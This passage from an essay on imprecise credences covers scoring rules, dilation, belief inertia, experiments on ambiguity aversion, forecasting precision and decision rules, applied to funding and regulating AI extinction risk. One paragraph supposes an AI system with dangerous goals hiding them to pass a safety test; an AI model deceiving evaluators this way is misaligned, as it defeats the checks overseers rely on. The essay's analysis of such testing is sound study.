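The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that separate prices reveal little about belief, since a person might refuse every bet that isn't wildly favourable. This is a fair point about measurement, because a wide gap between the two prices can come from caution as well as from thin evidence. But demanding a single price doesn't solve the problem. As Kaplan points out, someone who says 0.8 only because they have to say something doesn't thereby gain a reason for 0.8. A more troublesome objection, illustrated by an example of Elga's, is that a person with two prices may turn down a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit,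 but that is a problem about how to choose when the functions disagree.

### Scoring a credence against the truth

Other arguments are about accuracy, or how close credences come to the truth, rather than bets. A scoring rule measures this by assigning a penalty to each credence. The best-known rule, the Brier score, squares the distance between the credence and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. A forecaster with credence 0.6 in rain gets a penalty of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it rains and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

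A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters always expect a lower penalty from reporting their actual credence than from reporting anything else. The Brier score has this property. For a forecaster whose credence is p and who reports x, the expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected penalty is smallest when x = p. The forecaster with credence 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 from reporting 0.6, 0.25 from reporting 0.7 and 0.40 from reporting certainty. Some natural rules lack this property. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between the report and the outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.48 from reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 from reporting certainty, and would have a reason to exaggerate.

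Scoring rules provide another defence of the probability axioms. Suppose a person has credence 0.6 that humanity goes extinct this century and also credence 0.6 that it survives. Whichever happens, the two Brier penalties add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have given a total of 0.50 in either case, so the person could have been sure of doing better. Joyce has used arguments of this kind to defend the axioms in general. Fodor's complaint about enforcement does not apply to these arguments, because they do not depend on anyone settling a bet, but their own weak point is the choice of scoring rule.

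An imprecise credence is much harder to score than a precise one. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster who can only put the chance of rain somewhere between 50% and 70%. Classical scoring rules cannot score such a forecast. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no scoring rule for imprecise probabilities can be strictly proper if it gives each forecast a single number as its score.

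*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a simple argument. Suppose a person's only evidence about a coin is that its chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Joyce holds that their credal set should then include every value in that range. Now suppose some measure scores the accuracy of every belief state from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and that this imprecise state would score 0.75 if the coin landed heads. With the same outcome, a precise credence of 0 in heads would score 0 and a credence of 1 would score 1. If small changes in credence make only small changes in score, some precise credence in between must score exactly 0.75.

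That precise credence and the imprecise state are equally accurate if the coin lands heads. If one were more accurate for tails, nobody could have an accuracy-based reason to adopt the other. But a defender of the imprecise view thinks that some evidence requires the precise credence and other evidence requires the imprecise state, so neither can be worse in this way. The two must therefore be equally accurate for tails as well, and the pursuit of accuracy cannot explain why the evidence would require the imprecise state.

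A defender might reply that it is odd to score an imprecise state with a precise number. Schoenfield's second argument covers measures that use another kind of score, such as a set of numbers. The interval from 0.05 to 0.95 is centred on 0.5, so the person has the same attitude to heads as to tails. If accuracy depends only on the person's attitudes to the true proposition and the false one, the interval must score the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, and so must a credence of exactly 0.5. The interval therefore can't be more accurate than 0.5 in either case, because it would then be more accurate in both, and 0.5 would be a bad credence even for a coin the person knows to be fair.

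These results are most awkward for Joyce, who holds both that accuracy is the source of all norms of evidence and that some evidence requires imprecise credences. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly generalised version of the 2012 theorem to argue that nobody can hold both views. Schoenfield adds that, by the same reasoning, 0.5 is never more accurate than the interval, so accuracy also cannot explain why a person should have credence 0.5 in heads for a fair coin. Someone who wants accuracy to explain that requirement has to deny that the imprecise states are permissible.

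The proofs are less of a worry for people who never thought that all norms come from accuracy. The proofs show only a tie in accuracy between precise and imprecise credences, so they do not show that a precise credence would bring anyone closer to the truth. If Levi and Kaplan are right that a definite number can go beyond the evidence, a measure of distance from the truth may not detect that fault, just as it does not detect that a correct guess was lucky.

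The results also give the funder little help in choosing a number. The second argument applies only to intervals centred on 0.5, which excludes a credence in catastrophe of 1% to 30%. The first argument covers that interval, but the precise credence that matches it in accuracy can depend on the accuracy measure. Schoenfield also does not conclude that everyone needs a precise credence in everything. Schoenfield finds it implausible that anyone's evidence before the 2016 election required a credence such as 0.63451 in a Clinton victory, and suggests that it may sometimes be indeterminate what a person's credence is or should be.

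### The painted coin

On the standard view, a person who learns E replaces their credence in each claim X with the conditional probability p(X and E) / p(E). A person with a credal set updates every function in the set this way. Roger White devised a case in which this has a surprising result.

White picks a proposition X that another person, the observer, knows nothing about. White, who knows whether X is true, paints over a fair coin so that nobody can tell which side is heads, then writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. White tosses the coin in front of the observer, who has credence 1/2 in heads before it lands, and it lands with "X" facing up.

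Let x be the probability that one of the functions in the observer's set gives to X. "X" faces up if X is true and the coin lands heads, which has probability x/2, or if X is false and the coin lands tails, which has probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2. So the probability of heads, given that "X" faces up, is (x/2) / (1/2) = x. If "not X" had faced up, it would have been 1 − x. For three of the functions in the set:

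| Probability of X | Heads, before the toss | Heads, if "X" faces up | Heads, if "not X" faces up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the observer's credence in X covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, their credence in heads spreads to the same interval after the toss, whichever side faces up, an effect called dilation.

White thinks this case discredits imprecise credences. An observer who knows nothing about X seems to get no evidence about whether the coin landed heads from seeing "X". Yet the observer knows in advance that their credence in heads will spread to the whole interval [0, 1]. This appears to violate van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says roughly that a person's credence now should match what they expect it to be later. If the observer is certain to have a credence of [0, 1] in a minute, it is hard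 to see what justifies a credence of 1/2 now.

Joyce replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops his argument, that the writing on the coin is relevant. Someone who was sure of X would conclude from seeing "X" that the coin had landed heads, and someone who was sure that X was false would conclude that it had landed tails. The writing is irrelevant only for a person with credence exactly 1/2 in X, and the observer has no such credence. If the members of a committee disagreed about X but all knew that the coin was fair, they would disagree about heads too after the toss, and none of them would have made a mistake.

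Every function in the set obeys Reflection. Each gives probability 1/2 to seeing "X" and 1/2 to seeing "not X", so its expected later credence in heads is x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2. Reflection seems to be violated only if we look at just the interval for heads, which is the same after either result. The two later states still differ, because a function that gives heads a high probability after one result gives it a low probability after the other, as the last two columns of the table show.

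In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that Joyce's account combined with Reflection can lead to inconsistent beliefs. Topey concludes that defenders of imprecision must either give a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept precise credences in White's case. The force of this argument depends largely on whether Reflection applies to each credence function in the person's set or to their attitude as a whole. Reflection is compelling for precise credences because an expected future credence is an average. An interval from 0 to 1 has no average unless someone supplies weights, which is a reason to apply Reflection to each function separately. Even so, it is odd in practice for a person to be willing to bet on the coin at even odds now while knowing that in a minute they will not be.

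### A range that never narrows

Dilation widens a credence when it seems that the credence should not change. An imprecise credence can also fail to change when it seems that it should. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly one tenth are. A person with no idea which is true adopts a credence of [0, 1] in the all-green hypothesis, then draws a green marble. The credence stays at [0, 1], even though the draw seems to favor that hypothesis.

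A green marble is ten times as likely if all the marbles are green. A function that starts with probability h for the all-green hypothesis therefore moves to

h / (h + (1 − h)/10)

This raises 0.5 to about 0.91 and 0.01 to about 0.09. But 0 stays at 0, 1 stays at 1, and the formula rises continuously between them, so the new probabilities again cover all of [0, 1]. The same happens after every later draw, because however many green marbles the person sees, some function in the set started with an h small enough to cancel them out. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Removing the endpoints 0 and 1 doesn't prevent it, since the set still has functions arbitrarily close to 0.

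Walley accepted this result. He thought that complete ignorance is a trivial state from which nobody should expect to learn much, but that a credence merely close to [0, 1] can lead to reasonable conclusions. In the marble example, a starting credence of [0.001, 0.999] does allow learning, since three green marbles raise the lower probability to just over 0.5 and six raise it to 0.999.

Rinard argues that [0, 1] is not a rational credence to start with. Suppose a person knows that one urn, GREEN, contains only green marbles, and knows nothing about the colours in another urn, MYSTERY. The person should be more confident of drawing green from GREEN than from MYSTERY. In the standard model, this means that every function in the set must give green a lower probability from MYSTERY than from GREEN, and so a probability below 1. The same comparison holds if GREEN is replaced by an urn of a million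 marbles, all but one of them green, so every function must give green from MYSTERY a probability below 0.999999. A complete lack of evidence therefore calls for uncertainty, which rules out functions that assign extreme probabilities.

This is a strong argument against Joyce's 2005 recommendation of [0, 1] for such a case, but it doesn't settle which narrower interval is correct. Rinard doubts that any interval is exactly correct and proposes a weaker reading of the notation. On this reading, [0.00001, 0.99999] means only that no number outside the interval is the person's credence, and the status of the numbers inside is left open. Several intervals can then describe the same person accurately, some more specifically than others.

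Vague endpoints do little harm to learning in the urn case. A person whose lower probability starts at 0.00001 instead of 0.001 needs five green marbles instead of three to raise it above 0.5. Vague endpoints would do more harm where evidence is scarce and each piece is weak. Another proposal is to change the learning rule so that a person drops probability functions on which the evidence was extremely improbable, but nobody has yet worked this out in full.

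### What further research on AI risk is worth

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for people with precise credences, free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation. Dilation breaks this guarantee. Suppose the observer of White's coin can buy, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Before the observer looks at the coin, the ticket's expected value is $50 under every function in the set, so buying it has an expected gain of $10. After the observer looks, the expected value ranges from $0 to $100 across the set, and an observer who pays no more than the lowest of these values will refuse the ticket. Since this will happen whichever side faces up, the observer would do better in expectation, under every function in the set, to pay $5 to avoid seeing the coin.

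The evidence is useful, so the fault lies in how the observer handles disagreement among the functions. Someone whose credence in X was exactly 0.9 could buy the ticket after seeing "X" and refuse it after seeing "not X", for an expected gain of $25. The observer can also avoid the problem by buying the ticket before looking. Similarly, a funder who has good reason to support a project under every function in the set, and who expects the next study of AI risk to be open to opposite readings, can commit the money before reading the study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, work by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele partly restores Good's result for imprecise credences.

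A safety test can widen a range of credences. Suppose a funder's credence that an AI system has dangerous goals runs from 10% to 60%, and the system passes a test that every safe system passes. If half of dangerous systems would also pass, the range falls to between about 5% and 43%. But a dangerous system might hide its goals, and the funder may be unable to say whether half or nearly all such systems would pass. If the funder's set of credences pairs every starting credence with both pass rates, the range after the test runs from about 5% to almost 60%, which is wider than before. A study of how often dangerous systems pass would help this funder more than another run of the same test.

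Evidence may be too weak to settle a question even when everyone reads it the same way. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni imagines someone trying to decide whether work towards a pause in AI development would lower or raise the risk of an existential catastrophe. A pause could give safety research and political institutions time to catch up. It could also hold back safety-conscious developers while less careful ones continue, or take place when AI systems are still too unlike the dangerous ones for the extra time to help much. After a lot of thought, the person cannot say which effect is more likely. One consideration in favour is the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, which has nearly 34,000 signatures. If the number grew to 40,000, that would be further evidence in favour, but it might still be too weak to settle the question.

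The new signatures would lead someone who had judged the two effects exactly equally likely to judge one more likely, but DiGiovanni argues that they need not do so for a person whose credence is imprecise. Suppose the person's credence that a pause would lower the risk runs from 0.4 to 0.7, and that under every function the new signatures are 1.1 times as likely if a pause would lower the risk as if it would raise it. The range moves to about 0.42 to 0.72, which still includes 0.5, so the person has taken the signatures into account but still cannot say which effect is more likely.

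DiGiovanni concludes that much research on such questions could be futile. If a researcher studies only the tractable parts of a problem but the answer also depends on the intractable parts, the answer will remain indeterminate. Research can also do harm, for example by inspiring a worse version of a pause or drawing money away from something better.

The conclusion holds for research that cannot move the range far enough to settle which effect is more likely. In the example, evidence 1.5 times as likely if a pause would lower the risk would raise the bottom of the range to 0.5. A study that might produce evidence that strong could settle the question, but one that could yield a factor of 1.1 at most could not do so alone. Five independent studies that each yielded 1.1 in the same direction would be enough together, since 1.1⁵ is about 1.6. A funder who judged each of the five proposals by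 whether it could settle the question alone would reject them all.

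## What experiments show about people's credences and preferences

Ellsberg's argument starts from a prediction about which bets people will choose, and Lewis's defence of precision appeals to the success of forecasters who give exact probabilities. Economists and psychologists have tested both claims, and have also looked for people who cannot rank two options. Their results bear on whether people have precise credences and complete preferences, which is a different question from whether they should.

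### Ellsberg's bets in the laboratory

Economists call the preference for bets I and IV ambiguity aversion, because those bets have known chances of winning. How often it appears depends heavily on the experiment's design. *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency* (Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues, 2016) cites a comparison of earlier studies. In ten studies that offered a choice between an urn with equal numbers of two colours and an urn with an unknown mix, 66% of responses were ambiguity averse on average. The average was only 27% in seven studies that used a single urn like the one with 90 balls. In the single-urn design, participants count as ambiguity averse only if they prefer both I and IV, which someone choosing at random would do a quarter of the time.

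Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, also measured how strong the aversion is. They used decks of red, black and white cards, kept the mix of black and white unknown, and varied the share of red cards from question to question. They asked three questions to find r₁, the share of red at which a participant was indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, and three more to find r₂, the share at which the participant was indifferent between betting on "red or white" and betting on "black or white". A person with a single probability function has r₁ = r₂, because white wins under both two-colour bets and so favours neither. If that person also thinks black and white equally likely, both values are 1/3. For an ambiguity-averse person, r₁ is smaller than r₂, and at any share of red between the two they make both of Ellsberg's choices.

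Participants at Harvard and University College London each supplied four pairs of values. About a third of the pairs fell in the four cells around 1/3 on a 64-cell grid, compared with the one in sixteen expected from random answers. In the best-fitting model, participants started from roughly equal probabilities for black and white, then deviated towards the known chances 20% of the time and towards the unknown ones 10% of the time, which is modest ambiguity aversion. The rule of choosing the bet with the highest minimum expected value across every mix of cards participants could not rule out predicted their choices very badly.

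Binmore and colleagues suggest two reasons why they found less aversion than others had. Participants watched the experimenter count out the cards and a machine shuffle them, so they had little reason for the suspicion that Al-Najjar and Weinstein think explains Ellsberg's pattern. The test was also stricter, because it required aversion in both kinds of bet. In the last version of the experiment, 73% of the observations had r₁ below 1/3, which would have looked like widespread aversion if the experimenters had asked only about red and black. But the test also required r₂ to be above 1/3, and only 48% of the observations met that condition.

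Voorhoeve and colleagues later gave participants 25 plastic coins worth £1 each and let them lose up to 20 of them. Attitudes to ambiguity hardly changed. The experimenters asked each participant essentially the same questions four times to see whose answers were stable. On the web page for their data, they report that 28% of participants were highly inconsistent and about as many highly consistent. Ambiguity aversion was about equally common at every level of consistency. Consistent participants were much more likely to treat known and unknown chances alike. A preference for unknown chances was concentrated among inconsistent participants and may be mostly noise.

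Other experiments have found less ambiguity aversion for losses than for gains. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity aversion is the exception*, had more than 500 people choose between a bag of coloured chips with a known mix and one with an unknown mix. People stood to win or lose €20, with a chance of 50% or 10%. They were ambiguity averse when they had a 50% chance of a gain, but when they faced losses or a 10% chance, they were neutral or preferred the unknown mix. l’Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2017), in *Off the Charts*, tested almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion everywhere for gains, but much less for losses. An AI catastrophe is a loss, and on many estimates an unlikely one, so these experiments give little reason to expect people to avoid ambiguity about it.

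None of this shows that most people have precise credences. A preference for unknown chances conflicts with a single probability function as much as an aversion to them does. Cards also suit precise credences unusually well, because nothing favors black over white and equal probabilities are the obvious answer, whereas the future of AI has no such symmetry.

### People who decline to rank two gambles

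Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, looked for an event that would not prompt people to fall back on equal probabilities. They settled on whether the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. In the main experiment, 639 people recruited online compared pairs of gambles such as these:

| Gamble | Pays if the word is a verb | Pays if it is not |
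|---|---|---|
| A | $11 | $9 |
| B | $2 | $14 |

If p is the probability of a verb, A has an expected value of 9 + 2p dollars and B of 14 − 12p. The two are equal when p is 5/14, or about 0.36. If someone's credence runs from 0.3 to 0.4, B has the higher expected value at 0.3 and A at 0.4. Someone with an exact credence might also be unable to rank the gambles, because they do not know how much risk they are willing to take for a chance at $14. Nielsen and Rigotti call the first source of incompleteness imprecise beliefs and the second imprecise tastes.

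Each participant made 50 comparisons between gambles under each of two sets of rules. One set let them say that they preferred one gamble, ranked the two exactly the same, or did not know how they ranked them, while the other required them to pick one. To reward careful answers under the freer rules, the experimenters used those answers to estimate each participant's preferences, ignoring every "don't know". They then based any payment on what the estimate predicted the participant would choose in a new comparison.

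Thirty-nine percent of participants said at least once that they did not know. Participants gave this answer in about 3% of all comparisons, and the most undecided person gave it 17 times out of 50. Nielsen and Rigotti also counted reversals, in which a participant stated a strict preference when not forced to choose, then picked the other gamble when forced. They found that 95% of participants reversed at least once, and only 2% showed neither of these signs of incomplete preferences.

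The 39% figure is better evidence than the 98% figure, which also counts reversals. People who had complete preferences but made errors in 6% of comparisons would produce at least one reversal about 95% of the time, given about 50 chances to contradict themselves. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that some reversals may be errors, but point out that reversals were most common in the same comparisons where other participants most often said they did not know. Hidden incompleteness would produce this pattern, but difficult comparisons could also cause more errors. The open answers are harder to attribute to near-ties, because people tended to give them when the gambles were far apart, and took longest over these answers.

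Uncertainty about the word of the day explains little of this. Among participants who were unsure of their credence, 43% said at least once that they could not rank a pair, compared with 36% of those who were sure. One participant was certain that the probability of a verb was 40% and still could not rank 14 pairs. When the experimenters told a new group the exact probability, about the same share said they could not rank a pair. When they made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share rose to 76%. Better information about probabilities would therefore leave many people's preferences incomplete, and a funder who learned the exact risk of extinction could still be unable to rank some options.

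Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (*Difficult Decisions*, 2025) object that under this payment scheme honest answers need not be the most profitable. They also separate beliefs from tastes by having participants bet on which of two shapes is larger, with the same prize for either bet. Anyone who prefers more money to less should want to bet on the larger shape, so the only difficulty is telling which it is. For each shape, participants also state what chance of winning the prize in a lottery would be worth as much as the bet, and they may answer with a range. If the lottery they are then offered falls inside the range, a coin flip decides whether they get the lottery or the bet.

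A person with a single probability has no use for a range. Someone 60% confident in the left shape should take the bet over any lottery with a lower chance of winning, and the lottery over the bet if its chance is higher. Someone who judges each bet by its minimum expected value also has a single switching point for each shape. But suppose a participant gives a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes, and consider a lottery with a 54% chance of winning:

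1. The participant accepts a coin flip between this lottery and the left bet in place of the lottery itself, and does the same with the right bet.
2. If their preferences are complete, each coin flip must be at least as good to them as the lottery.
3. If they also like to hedge, or at least do not mind it, an even mix of the two coin flips must be at least as good as the lottery too.
4. Half the time the mix gives them the lottery, and half the time it gives them a bet on a randomly chosen shape, which wins with probability exactly 0.5. Their overall chance of winning is (0.5 × 0.54) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.52.
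5. Nobody who wants the prize considers a 52% chance of it at least as good as a 54% chance.

The contradiction disappears if the participant's preferences are incomplete, because accepting the coin flip then does not show that they rank it at least as high as the lottery. Halevy and colleagues report that many choices in their experiment fit a single probability. The choices that do not are almost always incompatible with the common models that combine a set of probabilities with complete preferences, and often with a much more general class of complete preferences. Halevy and colleagues think these choices can be described by a simpler model, in which a person has a set of probabilities and ranks one bet above another only when it is better under every probability in the set. This is direct evidence that imprecise credences can make preferences incomplete, even when only money is at stake.

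### What rounding does to a forecast

Even if many people lack exact credences, they might do better to adopt them. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether exact forecasts contain useful information, using a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The data consist of 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and compared the Brier scores before and after. The table gives the average increase in the penalty:

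| Forecasters | Seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters are the 2% of participants with the best results in a given year. Their percentage increases in penalty are so large partly because their original penalties were small. A forecaster who gives an event a 2% chance gets a penalty of 0.0004 if it does not happen. Rounding to two bands changes the forecast to 25% and the penalty to 0.0625. The median increases for superforecasters were much lower than the averages, at 10% for seven bands and 142% for two.

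Exact forecasts therefore contained information that rough categories lose, but the average superforecaster could make reliable use of only about 11 bands, each roughly nine percentage points wide. About three-quarters of all forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, so the tournament did not test distinctions as fine as one in a million. For forecasts below about 15%, rounding worsened the average Brier score across all participants but slightly improved the median. It improved both the average and the median under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more severely. Superforecasters still did much better in this range with their original numbers.

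Rounding is also an imperfect proxy for imprecision. Someone whose credence runs from 60% to 70% has not rounded it to 83%, the midpoint of the top third of the scale. The study compares fine numbers with coarse ones, so it doesn't show how a forecaster who reported a range would have done. Lewis cites results of this kind as only a weak consideration in favour of precise credences.

### From world politics to the far future

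Lewis relies more on the general track record of quick, precise guesses. On questions about elections, legislation and property prices, Lewis's Brier score averaged about 0.23, while the median forecaster scored about 0.32 on the same questions. These scores add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so answering 50% to every question would score 0.5.

Lewis argues that base rates often give a forecaster only limited help, in response to the objection that such questions have base rates and the far future has none. In early 2019, a forecaster estimating whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as White House chief of staff could look up staff turnover in that administration, but would still have to decide how far it applied to him. If the press then reported that his position was insecure, it would be unclear whether to raise a 10% chance of departure to 11% or to 67%. The forecaster has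 to connect weak evidence to the question through uncertain inferences, and may have missed something more important. Lewis thinks that judging the long-run effects of an action is harder but not different in kind, so similar guesswork should do better than nothing there too.

DiGiovanni replies that beating chance does not refute imprecise credences, because refusing to give a single number is not the same as picking one at random. Applying the forecasting record to the far future also requires a view about how well forecasting skill carries over, and the evidence for that view may be too thin for a precise credence. Forecasts about how an action would affect a civilisation with superintelligent machines involve causal paths that nobody has observed. They also combine many uncertain quantities, so modest imprecision in each accumulates. If a catastrophe requires five steps, and the probability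 of each given the earlier ones is between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of all five can be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

The forecasts in the tournament that Friedman and colleagues analysed were also short-term, made on average 76 days before the question closed. Lewis's argument therefore works best for the near-term parts of a claim about AI, such as whether a government will pass a certain law next year. A funder could reasonably use a precise estimate for that and a range for the law's effect on extinction risk.

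*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* adds that a good forecasting record is a poor test of how someone handles very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second does too but never reports less than 1%. Under the Brier score, the second forecaster's expected extra penalty on an event with probability p below 1% is (0.01 − p)², which is at most 0.0001. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, each would have to answer about a trillion questions for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Yet the first might put the risk of extinction at one in a million while the second puts it at 1%.

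An evaluator can detect such overestimates by examining the low forecasts separately, although the essay concludes that nobody could detect them in practice. If 300 unrelated events each had a 1% chance, the probability that at least one would happen is about 95%. A forecaster who gave 1% to all 300 and saw none happen would have good reason to go lower. But this would correct the forecaster's estimates only for the kinds of events on the list, and no list of past events resembles extinction caused by AI closely enough to settle whether the correction applies there.

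### Percentages and odds

The format of a question can greatly change the probability that members of the public give for human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2023 that their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). For extinction caused by AI, the median in this second format was 1 in 30 million.

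A difference this large reverses the conclusion of the expected-value argument. A $4 million project that removed a thousandth of a 5% risk of extinction would save 400,000 of the people now alive in expectation. If the risk were 1 in 15 million, removing a thousandth of it would save about half a person, while spending the $4 million on bed nets would save 1,000.

Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post presenting the institute's tournament, discussed what causes the effect. One thought that both formats bias the answer, since asking for a percentage draws people towards numbers between 1 and 99. The same commenter asked whether experts would be as easy to sway. Another expected the effect to persist even with hardly any examples, because people mostly see odds given for rare events such as winning a lottery.

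If people had a precise credence and reported it, the question's format should make no difference. They may instead have a very wide range of credences and report whichever number in it the question suggests. Or they may have no settled opinion, in which case a credal set describes them no better than a single number, since its upper and lower limits should not depend on the format either. The two medians also do not show how much any one person's answer would change with the format.

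### From what people do to what they should do

The 39% of participants who could not rank some gambles may have been making a mistake, as children do when they add wrongly. In discussing forecasts, Lewis distinguishes the claim that a precise probability accurately describes a person's uncertainty from the claim that people make better decisions when they act as if it does. Lewis is mainly interested in the second claim, which experiments can support when the outcomes eventually become known.

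Events can show whether a forecast of 10% was better than one of 40%, but they can't show that a person who could not rank two gambles should have preferred the first. The nearest test for preferences is consistency, and forcing people to choose seems to make them less consistent. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants violated transitivity (for example, by picking A over B, B over C and C over A) far more often when they had to choose. Incompleteness and indifference explained about a third of those violations. So even if a funder adopts a precise probability of extinction because of the forecasting record, that record is no reason to force a ranking of futures that the funder cannot compare.

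## Choosing when the probabilities disagree

A funder who keeps a range of probabilities still has to decide where the money goes. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, but it gives no answer when one option is best under some of the probabilities and another is best under the rest. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. Two people with the same range of probabilities and the same values can make opposite choices if they follow different rules, so whether imprecision blocks an expected-value argument depends partly on the rule.

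### Three options and one range

Suppose a regulator thinks the probability p of an AI catastrophe is somewhere between 0.001 and 0.10, and has no evidence that singles out a number in that range. The catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. The regulator can choose between doing nothing, imposing a strict measure that costs 20 units and halves p, and imposing a light measure that costs 12 units and cuts p by a quarter.

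| Option | Expected value | If p = 0.001 | If p = 0.04 | If p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −1000p | −1 | −40 | −100 |
| Light measure | −12 − 750p | −12.75 | −42 | −87 |
| Strict measure | −20 − 500p | −20.5 | −40 | −70 |

The strict measure beats doing nothing when the expected loss it prevents, 500p, exceeds its cost of 20, which happens when p is above 0.04. The light measure beats doing nothing only when p is above 0.048, and the strict measure is better than the light one whenever p is above 0.032. A regulator with a precise credence would therefore do nothing if it was below 0.04 and impose the strict measure if it was above, but this regulator's range includes values on both sides of 0.04.

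### Rules that leave the choice open

Maximality, a rule associated with Walley, excludes an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the credal set. It permits all three options here. Doing nothing is best at the bottom of the range, and the strict measure is best at the top. The light measure has a smaller expected loss than the strict measure when p is 0.001 and than doing nothing when p is 0.10, so neither alternative is better at every probability.

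Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set. The rule excludes the light measure, whose expected value is at least 2 units below the best option's at every value of p.

Levi's rule seems right about this case. The regulator could toss a fair coin, then impose the strict measure on heads and do nothing on tails. On average, that plan costs 10 units and cuts p by a quarter, the same cut as the light measure's. Its expected value is −10 − 750p, which is 2 units better than the light measure's whatever p is. If the coin toss counts as an option, maximality excludes the light measure too. The coin toss is also a better hedge for a cautious regulator. Its expected value is never more than 15 units below the best available, compared with 17 for the light measure, 19.5 for the strict measure and 30 for doing nothing.

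Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also describes a looser rule, interval dominance, which excludes an option only if its highest expected value is below some alternative's lowest. This rule is too loose, because it would permit a wasteful version of the strict measure that cost 21 units for the same protection. The two versions' ranges of expected values overlap almost completely, so neither excludes the other.

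Even the tighter rules often do not determine which option to choose. Jon Williamson thinks this indecision reveals a flaw in imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that one reason for adopting imprecise credences was to represent people who cannot say which option is better, so it is unsurprising that the model sometimes gives no answer. That is a fair defense of imprecise credences as a model of belief, but the regulator still has to choose what to do.

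Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that these rules give each probability function too much influence, since a single one can keep an option permissible even when all the others favor another option. Suppose the regulator's range ran from 0.039 to 0.10. Doing nothing would be best only at the very bottom of the range, and by at most half a unit, while the strict measure would be better by 30 units at the top. Both maximality and E-admissibility would still permit doing nothing.

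Levi's full theory supplements E-admissibility with conditions that depend on a person's values and can narrow the choice further. The regulator might, for example, pick whichever of the surviving options is safer, but would then have to say what "safer" means. The strict measure's lowest expected value is −70, against −100 for doing nothing, but doing nothing has the better worst outcome, because a catastrophe despite the strict measure would bring the total loss to 1,020 units.

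### Rules that settle the choice

Under maximin expected value, a person chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the credal set is highest. The lowest values here are −100 for doing nothing, −87 for the light measure and −70 for the strict measure, so by this rule the regulator should impose the strict measure. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed the best-known version in 1989. Gärdenfors and Sahlin, who devised the tennis matches, had proposed a version in 1982 in which the person first discards probability functions they consider too unreliable.

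Maximin gives definite advice and explains the popular choices in Ellsberg's urn. Its weakness in the regulator's case is that its recommendation depends only on the top of the range. If the range ended at 0.03 instead of 0.10, the lowest values would be −30, −34.5 and −35, and maximin would recommend doing nothing. Whether the range starts at 0.001 or 0.02 makes no difference. Yet the exact ends of the range are the hardest part to settle from the evidence about AI. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's filter helps only if the regulator can say at what point the probabilities become unreliable.

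The opposite rule, maximax, ranks options by their highest expected value. Those values are −1, −12.75 and −20.5, so doing nothing ranks first. The rule's obvious fault is wishful thinking, since it evaluates every option as if the most favourable probability were correct.

A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz mixes the two. It gives a weight α, between 0 and 1, to an option's lowest expected value and the remaining weight to its highest:

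- Do nothing: −100α − 1(1 − α) = −1 − 99α
- Light measure: −87α − 12.75(1 − α) = −12.75 − 74.25α
- Strict measure: −70α − 20.5(1 − α) = −20.5 − 49.5α

Doing nothing and the strict measure tie when 49.5α = 19.5, which gives an α of about 0.39. The light measure never ranks first, so the regulator should do nothing below that value and choose the strict measure above it.

It is hard to say how the regulator should choose α, because α measures the regulator's pessimism and no study of AI could reveal its correct value. Worse, in this example choosing α amounts to choosing the single probability that the regulator declined to give. Every option gets worse as p rises, so weighting the two ends of the range is equivalent to using the probability 0.001 + 0.099α, which reaches 0.04 when α is about 0.39.

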